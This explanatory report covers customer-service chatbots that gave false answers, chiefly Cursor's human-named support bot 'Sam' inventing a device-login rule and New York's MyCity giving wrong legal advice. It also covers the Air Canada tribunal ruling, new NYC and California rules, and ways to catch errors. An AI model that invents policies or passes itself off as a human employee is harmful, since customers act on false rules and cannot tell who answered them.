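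Anysphere may not have chosen the name to deceive anyone, since companies often give human names to software that they openly describe as software. But most readers will assume that a person wrote an unlabelled email signed with a human name. This matters more for a question about policy than for help with a forgotten password, because readers who think an employee has answered will assume that the employee knows the rule or has looked it up.

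In *Cursor's Masterful AI Customer Service*, an undated forum post, another customer described being misled in a similar way by automated emails so natural that they seemed to come from someone reviewing the file. When one email asked for an overdue payment, the customer replied and paid but heard nothing more, and the account was still restricted ten days later. The customer took the silence as proof that the sender was a machine and asked the forum how to reach a human.

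If the email had been labelled as automated, BrokenToasterOven might have asked for a person to confirm the rule before cancelling, and readers on Reddit would have known that the supposed announcement came from a bot. A label also makes it harder for a company to pass off an automated reply as an employee's considered decision.

But correct and incorrect answers carry the same label, so the label does not help customers tell them apart. New York City's chatbot disclosed that it was a machine and still gave shopkeepers false legal advice. Business owners there could at least look up the law. A Cursor customer who doubted Sam could read the terms of service, but to find out whether the company had just introduced a new login policy, they would probably have had to write to the same support address. A label is much more useful if it comes with a way to reach an employee who knows the answer.

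Melanie Warrick, cofounder of the healthcare company Fight Health Insurance, told Goldman that Cursor's support had repeatedly sent the same "canned, likely AI-generated response" about an error without solving it. She already suspected that a machine was answering, so labeling the replies as AI-generated would have made little difference. Sanketh Balakrishna, an engineering manager at the software company Datadog, said that having only an error-prone AI system to turn to could weaken customers' confidence in the support.

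### The extent of the damage and later use of AI

It is not publicly known which model wrote Sam's emails, or what instructions and documents Anysphere gave it. The AI Incident Database's entry on the case, *Incident 1039*, lists the model's developer as unknown.

The number of people who received the false rule is also unknown. The New York Times wrote that the bot had told "several customers", and The Register that "some folks" had received such replies. Reporters could ask New York City's chatbot the same question ten times and compare the answers, but Sam's replies went to private inboxes. The public learned of this one because a customer posted it, so Sam may have given other false answers, on other subjects, that nobody noticed.

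The number of cancellations is also unknown. The reports are based on what users announced online, and some may have changed their minds after Truell's correction. Cursor kept growing. It had more than a million daily users in 2025, and investors valued the company at $29.3 billion that year, as Fortune reported in 2026. That suggests the incident did no lasting commercial harm, although Cursor could have lost many customers and still grown quickly.

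The reported harm was also limited because Sam only made a false statement. Amr Awadallah, chief executive of Vectara, told Goldman that businesses were extremely worried about a hallucination combined with "a disruptive or even destructive action by the AI". Vectara sells tools to reduce such risks, so Awadallah had a commercial interest in the warning. Still, if Sam had been able to enforce the rule it invented, for example by suspending accounts used on two devices, the harm would have been harder to put right with an apology.

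In December 2025, Truell told a conference in San Francisco that Anysphere had automated roughly 80% of support tickets from its own employees, according to Fortune's *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (2025). He also described a system that answers employees' questions about the company. The 80% figure doesn't cover customer support. It measures how many requests the system handles, which could include those that get a confident wrong answer such as Sam's. Employees can catch such an answer more easily than customers because they can ask a colleague whether a rule exists.

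## 2024 to 2026: legal responsibility and safeguards for what chatbots tell people

In February 2024, a month before The Markup published its test of New York City's chatbot, a Canadian tribunal ordered an airline to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's false statement about refunds. Companies and regulators have cited the case ever since. It is the closest thing to a ruling on what happened at Cursor, but it is a poor guide to the New York case because the law treats mistaken advice from a government very differently.

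### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could get the reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept such requests after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets both ways and applied for the reduced fare within the week. After months of emails, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a refund.

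Moffatt brought a claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. The claimant must then show that the other party owed them a duty of care, negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and caused them a loss because they reasonably relied on it. Air Canada owed the duty because it was selling Moffatt a service. It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

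Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers summed this up as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Press accounts often attribute the "separate legal entity" wording to the airline. Rivers reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also rejected the defence that the correct rule was one click away, because Air Canada could not explain why customers should check one part of its site against another.

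He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, and 812.02 with interest and fees. The damages calculation contains two errors of ten dollars each. By the decision's own figures for fares, charges and taxes, Moffatt should have received 670.88 in damages.

The ruling has little force as precedent. Business Law Today notes that it came from a small-claims tribunal, not a court. Neither side had a lawyer argue its case, and an employee represented the airline. The legal scholar Steve Hedley told a mailing list of fellow specialists that it was "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it had used. Moffatt used the chatbot before ChatGPT was released, so it may well have shown an answer that an employee had written. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air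 Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, called the decision an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

The principle is still hard to dispute, and some American regulators share it. Katie Hass, director of Utah's Division of Consumer Protection, said that "the chatbot did it" would not excuse deceptive practices there, according to KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*. Under the tribunal's reasoning, a Cursor customer who bought a second subscription because of Sam's email could probably have claimed its price. The developer who cancelled had little measurable loss, particularly after the refund.

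The decision leaves open the effect of a disclaimer. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff but failed to produce them, so the tribunal never considered whether a clear warning would excuse a false answer. A company that tells customers not to rely on its chatbot can argue that relying on it was unreasonable. That argument is weaker if the company has made the chatbot the only practical way to ask.

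### Mistaken advice from a government

Kevin Kim, the city official who said of the Air Canada case, "That can't happen to government," was roughly right about the law, but the law here doesn't help shopkeepers. Courts are very reluctant to stop a public body from enforcing a rule because one of its employees misstated it. The remedy people usually ask for is estoppel, which prevents a party from going back on a statement that someone else has reasonably relied on.

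In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), the city gave a developer a permit for a 31-storey tower near Park Avenue, although the zoning rules limited part of the site to 19 storeys. Officials noticed the mistake during construction and revoked the permit for the excess floors. New York's highest court upheld the revocation, reasoning that an official's error could not cancel the zoning law and that a diligent developer could have discovered the true limit. The owner eventually took down 12 storeys.

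*Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) resembles a chatbot error even more closely. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder with a disability pension, asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing it. They told him an out-of-date rule and gave him an out-of-date form that stated it. He took on extra work, went over the current limit and lost six months of payments. The US Supreme Court ruled that an employee's bad advice could not entitle him to the money, because only Congress can authorise payments from the federal treasury. The Court did not rule out estoppel against the government in every case, but it left very little room for it in claims for money.

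A restaurant owner who refused cash on MyCity's advice could still have been liable for a fine. An inspector or judge might have shown leniency. New York's penal law also excuses some mistakes based on an agency's official interpretation of a statute, but it is untested whether a chatbot's answer counts as such an interpretation. Suing the city over the advice would also have been difficult, because New York courts generally require proof that the government owed the claimant a special duty beyond its duty to the general public.

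The rule is this harsh because an official's mistake could otherwise suspend a law, and one careless employee could deprive tenants or workers of rights that the legislature gave them. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that tells landlords they may refuse housing vouchers. But under this rule the owner bears the cost of the city's error, and the city has less financial reason than Air Canada to prevent it.

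### New York City's proposed rule

On 20 October 2026 the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on automated customer service. Its commissioner, Samuel Levine, said that companies "hid behind technology to ignore customer complaints". *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that the rule would cover any system, including old telephone menus, in which technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating, at any company doing business in the city.

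New York City's proposed rules would require a business to tell customers at the start that they are not dealing with a person. Failing to do so would be a deceptive trade practice, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*.

The duty to let customers reach a person is looser than the headlines suggested. If a business offered no way to reach one, the city would presume a violation, which the business could try to rebut. Ordinarily, a single step, such as pressing 0, would put the customer in a queue and give an estimated wait. When nobody is free or the wait is unreasonable, the business could offer one of seven alternatives, such as an email address, a contact form or a callback, according to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*.

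The provision closest to the two incidents would prohibit a business from promising customer service and then "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending people to unhelpful menus or giving them unresponsive, irrelevant or erroneous information. Because it is aimed at repeated failures to help customers, one confident false answer might not violate it, however much damage the answer did.

The fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 after that. These are trivial sums for a large company unless the city counts each affected customer separately.

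The city needs a rule partly because the department cannot challenge a practice as unconscionable until it has made a rule about it, as WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) explains. A bill introduced on 12 November would remove that requirement.

The department scheduled a public hearing for 19 November, and WilmerHale still listed the rule as proposed on 17 November. City rules normally take effect at least 30 days after an agency publishes the final text, so this one was very unlikely to be in force by early December. Levine also promised companies a transition period.

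One public commenter, who reported shouting at a pharmacy's AI phone system for more than four minutes to leave a message, wanted only a voicemail inbox. Chatbots Behaving Badly raised a more serious objection to the required records. A business would count the conversations that ended without a transfer to a person, and the conversations with customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. Neither count would show whether anyone solved the problem. Both would also miss a false answer that the customer believed, because that customer leaves satisfied and may not return.

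Business groups had already objected to a separate package of AI bills before the City Council. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the bills' broad definitions could cover routine customer service tools. Critics could make the same complaint about a rule that covers telephone menus, but the risk of a false or useless answer does not depend on how advanced the software is.

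### California's right to a human agent

California's governor signed the Right to Human Customer Service Act, Assembly Bill 1609, on 28 September, three weeks before New York officials called their proposal the first of its kind in the country. From 1 January 2027, the California act requires a good-faith effort to connect customers who ask for a person with one within 15 minutes, or to give them an appointment within one business day, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026).

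The law also forbids companies to present a chatbot as human and requires a clear disclosure. Local prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). One Slashdot reader predicted that companies would book the callback and then claim that the customer had not picked up.

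California's penalties are larger than New York's, but its law reaches fewer companies. It covers private businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (Faisal, 2026). Its main duties also do not concern whether a chatbot's answers are true, and a customer who has no reason to doubt an answer will not ask for a human agent.

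### How the rules would apply to Sam and MyCity

New York's rule would have required Anysphere to say at the start of Sam's email that a machine had written it, which the company promised to do after the incident. Anysphere would also have had to offer a way to reach a person, though an email address that employees read might have been enough. It is less clear whether the rule would have covered the false policy, since a single email is not "repeated" conduct, but press reports suggest that several customers received the same answer.

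The rule also might not protect all of Cursor's customers, because it rests on the city's Consumer Protection Law, which applies to goods and services bought mainly for personal, household or family use. A hobbyist's subscription qualifies, but one that a developer uses at work may not. California's law would not have helped, because Cursor's annual revenue in April 2025 was still below the $500 million threshold.

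MyCity almost certainly falls outside the New York rule. The Consumer Protection Law, as quoted by WilmerHale, covers trade practices in the "sale, lease, rental, or loan" of consumer goods or services. The city was not selling anything, and its chatbot's users were business owners. The same gap excludes the AI search in the city's 311 app. Mayor Mamdani's administration has therefore proposed duties that would apply to a pharmacy's phone menu but not to its own services. It could adopt the same duties for city agencies without waiting for a rule.

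### Safeguards against false answers

Telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot and letting them reach a person can help them after the chatbot has given a false answer. Preventing false answers is an engineering and staffing problem, and operators have several partial solutions.

The most restrictive safeguard is to have staff write every answer and let the software only choose among them. The software then cannot produce a rule that nobody wrote, but it can still choose the wrong answer, as people do. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, made 420 test calls to the help line for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The operators, who worked from prepared scripts, answered 61% of the calls accurately and 29% inaccurately, and the remaining 10% got no answer. Many errors occurred because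 operators did not find or use the script that addressed the question.

An operator can instead let the model write freely but require it to cite a source for each claim. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on commercial legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieve real legal documents and link to them. On more than 200 questions, the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, counting both false statements and citations that did not support the claim. These systems date from 2024, and newer ones probably do better. Still, somebody has to open the link and understand it, and Moffatt received a false answer even though it came with a link to the correct page.

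Britain's Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions from the government's website. It reported in January 2024 that nearly 70% of users called the answers useful, but concluded that accuracy was not yet high enough for a government site. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. The service kept to limited trials while it worked on these problems, whereas New York had opened its chatbot to everyone.

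Teaching the model to abstain takes little effort, and one added sentence nearly eliminated unsupported claims in Mohammadi's small pilot. But this works only when the model can detect that its passages are inadequate, and it does not prevent errors that come from an outdated page. It can also make a chatbot refuse questions it should answer, as New York's did with many questions after the city tightened its controls. For legal duties, such refusals may be acceptable if they direct the business owner to someone who knows the answer.

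Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and look for disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed a version of it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Their program groups the answers by meaning, so that "yes, you must" and "landlords are required to" count as one, and then calculates

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where each *p* is the share of answers in one group. If ten answers split five to five, *H* is 0.69. If they split nine to one, it is 0.33, and if all ten agree, it is zero. A high value is a reason to withhold the answer. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method gave a wrong answer a higher score than a right one 79% of the time on average, where guessing would manage 50%.

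The check cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. When ten Markup staff members asked about housing vouchers and got the same false answer, *H* was zero, and the check would have passed the answer as reliable. It would have been more likely to catch errors on questions that drew different replies on different days. Asking each question in several wordings would also help, since small changes in phrasing could change the chatbot's answers.

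Human reviewers can catch errors that a chatbot makes consistently, if they know the rules. The usual objection is cost, but the evidence on AI-drafted replies is encouraging. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers, some of whom received suggested replies they could edit or ignore. Those with suggestions resolved 15% more issues per hour. The study did not measure how often workers sent false statements of policy, and tired reviewers may approve false replies that sound right.

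In the summer of 2025, people asked MyCity roughly 36 questions a day. At ten minutes each, checking every answer before sending it would have taken only about six hours of work a day. Owners would have lost instant replies at midnight, but a person could have corrected each answer before they saw it. Checking every answer this way would not be feasible at the volume of calls 311 receives. At Cursor, an employee would probably have stopped Sam's email, though conflicting replies on the company's forum suggest that not every employee knew the device policy.

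Failing to test a chatbot before launch is harder to excuse than omitting any other safeguard. The operator writes questions with known answers, puts them to the chatbot and checks its replies. The Markup's reporters did essentially this with a handful of questions. City lawyers could have written a question for each of the roughly 2,000 provisions that matter to businesses, including some about things the law permits, to check whether the chatbot invented legal duties. A chatbot that is wrong 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of answering 300 randomly chosen questions without an error, so a clean result on that many is fairly strong evidence of a lower error rate, but ten questions would be too few.

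*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a similar test for customer service. It gives models a shop's or airline's written policy and has them deal with simulated customers. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half of the tasks. In the shop, it succeeded on all eight attempts at the same task less than a quarter of the time. Models have improved a great deal since. By September 2025, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86% for the shop and 70% for the airline on a revised version, and current models are stronger still. The benchmark mostly checks whether the model took the right action, such as issuing a permitted refund, so it would not necessarily penalise a model that did this but misdescribed the rule. It also supplies the complete policy, which New York's chatbot and Sam may not have had.

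### How often human help lines are wrong

It is fair to compare chatbots with people who do the same job. In a second 2004 audit, the GAO made 300 calls to the centres that answer doctors' questions about Medicare billing policy, and only 4% of the replies were both correct and complete. Other phone lines do much better. The Internal Revenue Service, for example, has reported accuracy above 90% for its telephone answers on tax law.

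The New York auditors estimated that MyCity was roughly 85% to 93% accurate, which is high next to the Medicare lines, but the figures are not directly comparable. The GAO chose its questions to test knowledge of policy, while MyCity's average includes whatever people typed. A fair comparison would put the same questions to the chatbot and to 311's operators, but the city has published no such test.

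Human operators' errors also tend to be less uniform than a chatbot's. If each operator had an independent 29% chance of being wrong, a caller who tried three would get three wrong answers only about 2% of the time. Real operators share scripts and training, so their mistakes overlap more than that, and the GAO found that accuracy varied widely from question to question. Still, a second call to a help line may reach someone who knows the rule, whereas MyCity usually repeated its error when asked again about housing vouchers.
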